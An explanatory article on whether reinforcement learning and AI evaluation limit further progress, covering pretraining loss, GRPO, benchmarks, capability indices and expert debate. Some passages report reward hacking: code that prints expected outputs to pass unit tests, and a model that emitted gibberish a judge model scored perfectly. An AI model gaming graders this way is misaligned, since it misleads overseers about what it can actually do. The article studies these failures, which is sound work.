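# Are AI evaluation and reinforcement learning bottlenecks to further progress?

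## How language models are trained, rewarded and tested

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have been trained further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with tools. Much of that further training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and is adjusted to favour whatever scored well. Developers and outside testers also run evaluations, in which they set the model tasks to find out what it can do. AI companies have relied heavily on both RL and evaluation since late 2024, and researchers disagree about how much more progress the two can bring. Critics argue that RL costs too much or that models learn too little from it, and that the tests used to guide it no longer measure what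 matters.

### Pretraining and log-perplexity

Training starts from a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are random. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that the model processes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) from a large body of text and assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the true sequence more probable, and the process repeats. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence.

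The usual measure of success is log-perplexity, which also goes by the names cross-entropy and pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each position one looks up the probability that the model gave to the word that really comes next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results. With invented probabilities, and counting each word as one token, the sum looks like this:

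| Next word | Probability given to it | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The four logs add up to 10.82, so the log-perplexity is 10.82 / 4, or about 2.70. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of about 15, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were picking among 15 equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. A better model might give "chocolate" a probability of 0.08, which would bring its log-perplexity down to 2.36 and its perplexity to between 10 and 11.

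These numbers can be compared only when they are measured on the same text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured 13 of its base models on one fixed set of its own code, which it had held out for this purpose. Comparing models from different companies is harder because scores also depend on the training data and on the tokenizer, the rule that cuts text into tokens, as the blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Log-perplexity also leaves out everything done to a model after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stresses that it does not depend on the RL stage at all.

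### Post-training

A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. In the early years, according to Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, testers had to put three to eight or more solved examples before each question so that the model would continue the pattern. Post-training, which is all training after pretraining, removed the need for these examples.

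Its first part is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The model is again trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists of instructions followed by good responses, and the model learns to respond in the same way. A person or another model must first write the good responses.

The next method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compared pairs of answers and marked the one they preferred. Developers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Much of chatbots' conversational manner comes from this training. But the score estimates how much people would like an answer, and they may like a proof that is wrong.

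Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the estimate with an automatic check. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the version used for mathematics. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then puts its final answer in a marked box. A program compares the boxed answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Training aims to maximize the average reward. For programming tasks, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run the model's code and compare its output with the expected output. The model generates its own attempts and is rewarded only for the result, so no one has to demonstrate the reasoning.

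Longer tasks require more setup than a question and an answer key. To repair software, for example, a model needs the files, a terminal for running commands, and tests that the repaired software must pass. Developers package the task, its tools and its grader (whatever scores an attempt) as an environment, which lets the model attempt the task repeatedly from the same starting point.

People disagree about what this stage adds. In Raschka's view, pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Kaplan writes that the RL stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

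### One step of GRPO

A training method has to work out how to change a model's billions of parameters from rewards of 1 or 0. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is widely used for this. It compares the model's attempts at the same question with each other.

The model first writes a group of answers to the same question. They differ because the program picks each token partly at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. The grader scores every answer. GRPO then works out an advantage for each one, by subtracting the mean reward of the group and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

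advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the group has eight answers and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 apart from rounding. Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight and gives advantages slightly closer to zero.

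Finally, the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of correct answers more probable and those of wrong answers less probable, in proportion to the advantages. To limit the change, it tracks the ratio between each token's new probability and its probability when the answer was generated. Once that ratio has moved far enough in the desired direction, moving it further doesn't improve the algorithm's objective. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning*, which used groups of 16 and a later variant of GRPO called DAPO, set the limit at a rise of 28% or a fall of 20%. Standard GRPO also penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. The cycle then repeats with the next batch of questions.

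A correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are correct. If a fraction *p* of the group is correct, the advantage of each correct answer is √((1 − *p*) / *p*). When one answer in eight is correct, it gets +2.65; when seven are correct, each gets +0.38. The method is crude in that it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In the experiments just mentioned, an answer could run to 20,480 tokens. A sound step in a failed attempt would be penalized as much as the step that ruined it, and a lucky guess at the end of bad reasoning would earn the full advantage.

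Now suppose that all eight answers are wrong. Every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so every numerator in the formula is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs commonly add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. All eight advantages are then 0, and the rewards provide no basis for updating the model. The same happens when all eight answers are correct. With this kind of RLVR, the model can therefore learn only from questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

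This is a serious restriction for hard problems. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of four, about 10% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, 92% of groups will contain no success, and doubling the group size to 16 only lowers this to 85%. Whether training can get started on a problem therefore depends on the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which researchers call pass@*k*.

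### Benchmarks and capability indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. MMLU, a long-standing example, consists of multiple-choice questions, such as one about GDP per head in the United States in 1850. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix problems in real software, and tests check whether each fix works. Other benchmarks use a second model to judge the answers.

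Lambert argues that a model's score depends on the whole test setup, including the prompt, the time limit and the harness, the program that feeds the model information and carries out its commands. His most extreme case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. On one of its environments, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-built one. Chance also affects scores, but far less. For most benchmarks of the reasoning era, he puts the noise from rerunning the same test on the same model at 0.25 to 1.5 percentage points.

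Any one benchmark covers a limited range of ability. While it is too hard, every model scores near zero. Later the strongest models all crowd near the top and the benchmark no longer separates them, a state known as saturation. A capability index gets round this by joining many benchmarks of differing difficulty on one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

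expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the exponent is 0 and the expected score is 50%. The score approaches 100% as C rises above D and 0% as C falls below it. The slope determines how quickly the score changes with capability. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on the first and 25% on the second, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steeper benchmark better distinguishes models of similar capability, but over a narrower range.

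Epoch AI has only the scores, so it estimates C, D and α statistically, by finding the values of all three that together best fit all the scores. This is possible because some models have taken both easy and hard benchmarks. Their results determine how far apart those benchmarks are in difficulty, so a model that has taken only one of them can still be placed on the common scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, and gives an uncertainty range for nearly every value.

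The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would not change its predictions. The scale needs arbitrary anchors, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model's score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, GPT-4 from March 2023 scored about 126 and Claude Fable 5 from June 2026 scored about 162, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166.

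The index assumes that one number can sum up a model. Ho and colleagues concede that this is not the case but defend the assumption as the simplest thing that might work, and the index's predictions do fit most well-covered benchmarks. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. Epoch AI also warns that the index will overestimate a model if its developer tunes it to particular benchmarks.

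### The same grader as test and as reward

The same grader code can be used for evaluation and training. Developers can run it on a finished model and report the average score as an evaluation, or pass the scores to GRPO as rewards. The company Prime Intellect hosts a public hub of more than 2,500 environments that serve both purposes, and Lambert sees the field moving towards shared code for training and evaluation.

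When the same grader is used for evaluation and training, a flaw in it harms both. For example, some unit tests will pass a program that prints the expected outputs without computing them. Such a test overstates what the model can do when used in an evaluation, and using it as a reward trains the model to write programs like this, which is a form of reward hacking.

Wrong answer keys work in the same way. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions from experts, includes a question asking which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson. Lambert objects that oganesson is probably a solid, probably reactive, and synthetic, with only about five atoms ever made. In a test, a model that answers correctly loses one point because of the bad key. In training, if two attempts out of eight name oganesson, those two receive +1.73 and the other six −0.58,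 so the model becomes more likely to repeat the mistake. If a developer finds such errors after a training run, the model has already learned from them, whereas testers can correct old results. Epoch AI rescaled the scores for the first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, when 43% of its problems outside the top tier turned out to have errors.

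## The bottleneck argument and its premises

A bottleneck is the constraint that currently limits output. Relaxing it raises output, while relaxing any other constraint changes little or nothing. If a bakery's mixer can prepare dough for 100 loaves an hour but its oven can bake only 60, the bakery makes 60 loaves an hour, and adding a second mixer doesn't change that. Adding a second oven raises output to 100, and the mixer becomes the bottleneck.

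People also use "bottleneck" for ceilings, inefficiencies and slowdowns. A ceiling is a limit that no amount of spending can raise. If the bakery can't get flour for more than 80 loaves an hour at any price, it can't bake more than that. An inefficiency means that each gain takes more resources than it should. An oven that burns three times as much gas as it should can still bake every loaf the owner is willing to pay for. A slowdown is a fall in the rate of growth. A bakery that raised its output by 20 loaves an hour last year and by 10 this year is still growing, but more slowly.

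Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company SSI, used "bottleneck" in its strict sense in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). He said that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but computers too small to prove them, so the bottleneck was compute. He thinks ideas are now scarcer. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom, needed two graphics processors, and no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. But he also said that more compute helps a company build the best possible system, especially when its rivals use the same methods. The bottleneck therefore depends on whether the goal is to test ideas or to build the best system.

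In AI research, improving one input can also make another more productive. For example, better pretraining makes a model's attempts more likely to succeed, which gives RL more to learn from. In practice, the useful question is which improvement would add most to progress.

### Yao's "The Second Half"

In *The Second Half* (April 2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, divides the history of AI into two halves. In the first, researchers invented training methods and used benchmarks mainly to show that the methods worked. Most of the prestige went to the methods. The transformer paper had more than 160,000 citations, while the workshop report for its main benchmark had about 1,300.

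Yao thinks this period ended because "RL finally generalizes". RL needs an algorithm, an environment and some prior knowledge, and for decades researchers worked mostly on the algorithm. OpenAI then tried to turn the digital world into a set of environments. Its agents mastered the video game Dota but were far from being able to use a computer for general tasks, and what they learned in one domain didn't transfer to another. They lacked the prior knowledge needed to generalize, which a model gets from pretraining on text.

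Even with that, a language model Yao trained on text-based games in 2019 took millions of RL steps to improve at a single game, and the skill didn't carry over to new ones. Models also needed to reason in words before acting. In classical RL theory this looks like a terrible idea, because a thought changes nothing in the outside world and there are infinitely many possible thoughts. Yao compares it to hiding a prize in one of two boxes and then adding infinitely many empty ones. He suggests, while admitting the explanation is incomplete, that pretraining has already made the model familiar with these thoughts, and that having some of them helps it choose the right action.

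With these pieces in place, one recipe could handle software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics and operating a computer with mouse and keyboard. Yao writes that a specialised method might improve results on its task by 5%, while the next general reasoning model improves them by 30% without being designed for that task. Researchers can create harder benchmarks, but the recipe solves each new one sooner than the last. He concludes that training now matters less than deciding what to train models to do and measuring whether they can do it.

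Yao's main evidence is what he calls the utility problem. AI had beaten world champions at chess and Go and outscored most people on bar exams, yet the economy had barely changed. He suspects that this is because tests differ from real work in basic ways, and he gives two examples. The first is that in a test the model usually receives a task, works alone and gets a score, whereas a customer-service agent has to go back and forth with the customer. Some benchmarks do include this kind of interaction, with real people in Chatbot Arena and a simulated user in tau-bench.

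Yao's second complaint is that evaluations assume tasks are independent. A tester runs 500 tasks separately and averages the scores. But a software engineer at Google gets better at fixing problems in the company's code as she becomes familiar with it, while an AI agent doesn't gain that familiarity by working through many problems in the same code. Yao says that methods for long-term memory exist, but that academic researchers lack benchmarks that would show why those methods are needed.

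He therefore wants researchers to design tests around real-world usefulness, apply the existing recipe, and add new components where it falls short. In his account, RL has capacity to spare and evaluation is the bottleneck. His argument is weakest where he infers from AI's small economic effect that the tests are bad. Companies may have been slow to adopt AI, or the models may have lacked abilities that changing the tests would not supply. Patel took the second view in December 2025, arguing that human-like AI workers would be easier to bring into a firm than new employees are.

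### Critics of reinforcement learning

Other critics place the constraint in RL itself, though they disagree about what is wrong with it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025) that "reinforcement learning is terrible" but that everything before it was much worse. He objected that training reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns, whereas a person would review the work and judge its parts. He expected language models to need perhaps three to five more major changes to their training algorithms.

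Two months later, Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* credited RLVR with most of the year's progress. He wrote that RLVR offered so much capability per dollar that it took over compute meant for pretraining, and that models stayed about the same size while their RL runs grew much longer. The two statements are compatible, because a training method can waste most of its computation and still be the best use of money.

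Karpathy reversed his view of AI agents. In October he said that they "just don't work" and that fixing them would take about a decade. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* presents this as part of a wider shift among experts. The reversal counts against Karpathy's timetable, but not against his account of how RL wastes information. He also still thought progress would be uneven. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, an account of his April 2026 talk, cites models that excel at code and mathematics but give foolish advice about whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash. DoNews reported that he joined Anthropic in May.

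Sutskever starts from the same puzzle as Yao, that models do very well on hard tests but their economic impact lags far behind. He describes a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspects this happens partly because developers want good scores at release and so build RL environments that resemble the tests. He compares the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and says that a classmate who did nearly as well after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

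Sutskever sees evaluation as part of the problem, but thinks the root cause is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He treats RL's slowness as a separate problem of inefficiency. A value function, which estimates partway through an attempt how well it is going, would save computation, but he thinks developers could get the same results more slowly without one. He expects that fixing poor generalisation will require new research. He thinks 100 times more scale would make some difference, but doubts it would transform everything. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Co-Founder Sutskever Joins the Skeptics*, reported growing doubt among researchers about whether RL could lead to human-level AI.

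Patel's own objection is about learning on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he noted that AI companies were paying for environments that teach models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such things for themselves, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. He considered the reply that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepted this for browsers and other common tools, but thought that most jobs depend heavily on company-specific skills.

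By June 2026 Patel had softened his position. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he still saw little clear progress in how much models learn from a given amount of data. But he argued that a company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, so even "ludicrously inefficient" training can pay for itself on common tasks. He left open whether AI systems doing research could solve the problem of inefficient learning despite learning inefficiently themselves. In September he published *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion with John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, under the heading "We're nowhere near the ceiling."

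Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL, and his former student Khurram Javed take a more radical position. They object to models that stop learning and to relying on people for the material models learn from, though they accept learning from reward. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes their new company, Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

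The call for "new methods" covers several proposals. Karpathy wants training that can tell good steps from bad ones, Sutskever wants better generalisation, and Patel, Sutton and Javed want models that keep learning after deployment. Yao would start with how models are tested.

### The argument in eight steps

The bottleneck argument combines separate claims by these people, none of whom defends all of it. It has seven premises and a conclusion. Each can be wrong on its own, so for each one, the table gives an observation that would count decisively against it.

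| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| 1. Recent progress leaned heavily on RL. | New base models given a fixed amount of RL improve about as fast as the models companies release. |
| 2. More RL costs too much. | Further RL keeps producing similar gains at a cost that the models' earnings cover. |
| 3. RL cannot take a model beyond its base model. | After RL, a model solves problems that its base model fails in any feasible number of attempts. |
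| 4. RL works only where success can be checked automatically. | RL improves work such as legal advice, as judged by experts who don't know which model wrote it. |
| 5. The graders used in RL are faulty. | Gains from RL hold up when people carefully regrade the work. |
| 6. Benchmarks no longer separate the strongest models. | Current tests show gaps between those models well above the noise from rerunning them. |
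| 7. Scores do not track useful work. | Models with higher scores reliably complete more real work to an employer's standard. |
| 8. Therefore, further progress needs new methods. | Progress continues at its recent rate with existing methods. |

Premises 1 to 5 concern training. The conclusion needs premise 1, or at least the claim that future progress will depend on RL, because otherwise RL's limits would matter little. Pretraining loss can help test this, since it excludes RL and, as Kaplan points out, can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The conclusion also needs a strong version of premise 2, 3 or 4, any one of which could be enough. Premise 5 by itself mostly implies a need for better graders, which existing methods could provide unless every repair leaves new faults to exploit.

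The argument also depends on an unstated premise that no other existing method can make up for slower progress from RL. Even if RL stopped helping, companies could still improve pretraining or use more inference compute, which is the computation used when a model runs. Someone who accepts premises 1 to 5 can therefore still reject the conclusion.

Premises 2 and 3 are logically separate, since RL could be expensive without having a ceiling, or cheap until it reached one. Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that RL is inefficient, even though it works. Pretraining gives a learning signal at every token, while RL may give one number after hundreds of thousands of tokens, and generating those tokens costs much more than reading them.

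In practice, a high enough cost can look like a ceiling. Patel showed why in an earlier essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. Suppose the answer is a single token and the model has probability *p* of getting it right. Seeing the correct answer, as in pretraining, provides −log₂ *p* bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Learning only whether an attempt was right provides, on average, at most

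−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. At *p* = 0.5, both come to 1 bit. At *p* = 0.01, they are 6.6 bits and 0.08, and at one in 100,000 they are 16.6 bits and about 0.0002. Patel thinks this shortage of information on rarely solved problems explains why RLVR seems mostly to bring out abilities that the base model already had. He also concedes that the bits from RL are more valuable, because they bear directly on how to do a task. Nor is the limit one of principle. The Go program AlphaGo discovered new strategies through RL, helped by playing against opponents of about its own strength, which kept its chance of winning near one half.

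If premises 1 and 3 are both true, recent progress came from drawing out abilities that base models already had. Those untapped abilities would eventually run out unless pretraining added more. Karpathy's remark that companies spent 2025 working through an "overhang" is consistent with this, though it doesn't establish that there is a limit.

A trade-off links premises 4 and 5. Developers can extend RL to tasks without an automatic check by using another model as the judge, but the model in training may learn to produce bad answers that the judge scores highly. Karpathy told Patel about a run in which the reward suddenly jumped to perfect, although the solutions trailed off into "dhdhdhdh". The judge's training data had included no such text, and it gave the solutions full marks.

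Premises 6 and 7 are both about measurement, but either can be true without the other. A test may rank models clearly on a skill that nobody needs, and a test of useful work may become too easy. Neither premise directly shows that models have stopped improving. Poor tests hold back progress only if they lead developers to train for the wrong things. The problem in premise 6 is the easier one to fix. Epoch AI notes that Claude Mythos scored 80% on a long-context benchmark where earlier models had scored below 40%, and suggests keeping the classic format but making the tasks longer. Yao thinks that harder tests of the same kind would not address the real problem, so his argument rests on premise 7.

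This is a problem for anyone who holds all seven premises. Most of the evidence for premises 1 and 2 comes from benchmark scores, including the calculations by the philosopher Toby Ord that Patel cites on the cost of RL. If scores are a poor measure of useful work, then a high cost per point is only weak evidence that useful progress is expensive.

The conclusion has a similar problem with the word "new". Sutskever wondered whether a more productive use of compute should count as scaling or as something else. If every improvement to RL counts as a new method, the conclusion is almost certainly true but predicts very little. To make it a useful forecast, its defenders would have to say in advance which changes, such as continual learning, would count as new and how much progress they expect without them.

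## How much recent progress came from reinforcement learning

Premise 1 of the bottleneck argument is that recent progress depended heavily on RL. Testing this directly, by applying the same amount of RL to successive base models, would be expensive. The nearest substitute is to hold pretraining loss fixed instead. Measurements that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 make it possible to compare the abilities of models whose base models predict text equally well. Pretraining loss can't explain a gap in ability between such models, and RL is the obvious candidate.

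### OpenAI's flat years

On 22 November Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and of an unreleased model. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists several of the values. The log-perplexity is about 0.904 for GPT-4o, from May 2024, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for the unreleased model, which correspond to perplexities of about 2.47, 2.14 and 2.08. These perplexities are far below the 15 in the chocolate example because code is repetitive.

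Pachocki sees RL mainly as a way to harness what pretraining creates. He favours log-perplexity as a measure because it covers many abilities in one number, saturates less easily than a benchmark, and is available before RL begins. If better pretraining had driven most of OpenAI's progress, log-perplexity should have fallen steadily as the models improved.

thezvi points out that GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, differ little in loss. Yet GPT-4 scores about 126 on Epoch AI's index, while Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-5.2 at about 152. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress over this period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss.

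Part of this flat stretch may be an artefact of tokenization. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the published values may not correct for the change. A tokenizer that splits the same code into fewer tokens spreads the same total uncertainty over fewer predictions, which raises the average. With 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the whole text equally well would go from 0.90 to about 0.95. That increase is a third of the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, so an uncorrected change could hide an improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It would not affect comparisons between models that use the same tokenizer.

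### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the losses of the Claude models and set both companies' losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. 机器之心 reports these figures from his charts:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
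| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), this means that Claude's loss values cannot be compared with OpenAI's, but the slopes of the two curves can.

OpenAI's first reasoning models were o1 and o3. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of that gain to RL. Across the three Sonnets that Anthropic released between June 2024 and February 2025, the score rose by 10.5 points with no change in loss to three decimal places. One would expect this pattern if the companies had kept the same base model, or a very similar one, and improved what they did with it afterwards.

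Like GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, but it had a better base model. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score 10 points higher. Within about a year of GPT-4o, then, OpenAI had gained 10 points by improving pretraining and 22 by developing reasoning models. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Kaplan concludes from these results that a limit based on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the stronger model.

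These comparisons support premise 1 for late 2024 and 2025. They are better evidence than the general observation that faster progress happened alongside more RL, because they hold one other possible cause nearly constant, though other factors still vary.

### What else can raise scores at the same loss

Anything that improves a finished model without improving its base model's predictions shows up as a gain at fixed loss. For example, a company can train a model to imitate better responses written by experts, or it can use distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. If the stronger model acquired its skill through RL, the student benefits from that RL without undergoing any itself. Whether this counts as progress from RL depends on the question, because RL produced the skill but the student's developer needed only imitation to copy it.

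The effect of longer reasoning is harder to separate from that of RL. GPT-4o answers almost immediately, whereas o1 and o3 first write a long chain of thought, which uses more inference compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier use of RL, more inference compute and reasoning tokens all arrived within the same few months, so their effects are hard to tell apart. The effects also depend on each other, because RL did much to teach models to use a long chain of thought well, and without that skill they would gain little from the extra tokens.

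Epoch AI found one exception to the acceleration. Progress on the second version of WeirdML continued along the same linear trend when reasoning models appeared. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on conditions like these. If so, progress accelerated on the kinds of task that companies had used for RL and not on others. This is weak evidence because it comes from one benchmark, and the limits on attempts and tools may also have reduced how much the models could benefit from extra computation.

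The base models may also differ in ways that loss doesn't capture. Kaplan lists changes that would make a base model's loss look worse without harming its performance after RL, such as altering how quickly the parameter updates shrink at the end of pretraining, or adding a second training objective alongside next-token prediction. Conversely, adding worked mathematics to the pretraining text might barely change a model's loss on OpenAI's code but give RL on mathematics problems a much better starting point. Some of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 could in principle come from changes like this.

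For these reasons, "post-training and longer reasoning" is a more accurate description of the gains at fixed loss than "RL". RL probably still accounts for a large part of them, because the other contributions were closely tied to it.

### An estimate from open-weight models

The OpenAI and Anthropic comparisons involve only a handful of models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure the same effect across many developers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so Ivanov could compute the base models' losses independently. The sample was 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, for which both an index score and the base model were available. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for the machine.

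The method is a linear regression, which finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make this equation fit the models best:

index score = *a* + *b* × log-perplexity + *c* × release date

Ivanov adjusted the log-perplexities to remove the effect of different tokenizers. The coefficient *b* is the change in score associated with a change in loss, and *c* is the yearly gain among models with the same loss. The estimate of *c* was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Under the index formula, a 6.9-point gain would raise a model's score from 50% to about 63% on WeirdML and to about 81% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope.

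Over the same period, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%, so on this estimate about half of the improvement did not depend on better base models, at least as measured by loss. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but much of that may reflect the wide range of model sizes. Newer models also tend to have better base models, so the effects of date and loss are hard to separate with only 19 cases. The estimate changed more when Ivanov looked at a single developer's models, though 52% stayed within the error bars.

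The 52% could overstate RL's share, because the release date stands in for everything that improved over time, including imitation, distillation, longer reasoning and any improvements in the base models that the loss doesn't capture. Distillation may matter more here than at OpenAI or Anthropic, since developers of open models can learn from the outputs of stronger closed ones.

However, the sample includes only reasoning models, so the regression leaves out the jump that came with the first ones. That jump was 15.5 points on Anthropic's index between GPT-4o and o1. Including it would raise the estimated share of progress that came from outside pretraining.

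### RL arrived at different times

The regression averages over 18 months, but individual companies didn't all speed up together. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, compares each company's best models over time. OpenAI's index scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's didn't speed up then, but roughly doubled their pace in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping to write its code. nostalgebraist suggests it could instead be the same gain from large-scale RL, arriving a year later. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor, and nobody had attributed OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 to coding agents, which were much weaker then.

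Anthropic's loss data complicate this explanation. The Sonnets had already gained 10.5 points at constant loss by February 2025, so post-training was producing gains before progress accelerated in late 2025. By April 2026 Anthropic's loss had fallen from 0.279 to 0.250, so its base models improved during the same period, and better pretraining could have contributed to the acceleration. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so RL and the longer reasoning it made useful account for most of OpenAI's progress from the autumn of 2024 to the end of 2025.

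Earlier post-training relied more on imitation and human feedback, and it seems to have improved OpenAI's models much less. GPT-4 scored about 126 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on both versions, which suggests their scores are comparable. On these figures, OpenAI's flagship model gained almost nothing from March 2023 to May 2024.

### The faster fall in loss in 2026

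OpenAI's curve then became much steeper. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the published values. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit, so the acceleration does not depend on it. The size of the speedup is uncertain because so few models fall after the break, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

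Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI measured its models on code, and recent models have trained with more emphasis on code. Shifting the training data towards code makes a model better at predicting code even if it gets no better at predicting other text, so the measurement could exaggerate how much pretraining improved. thezvi doubts this explains the curve but accepts that it might, and adds that OpenAI concedes the set of held-out code is small.

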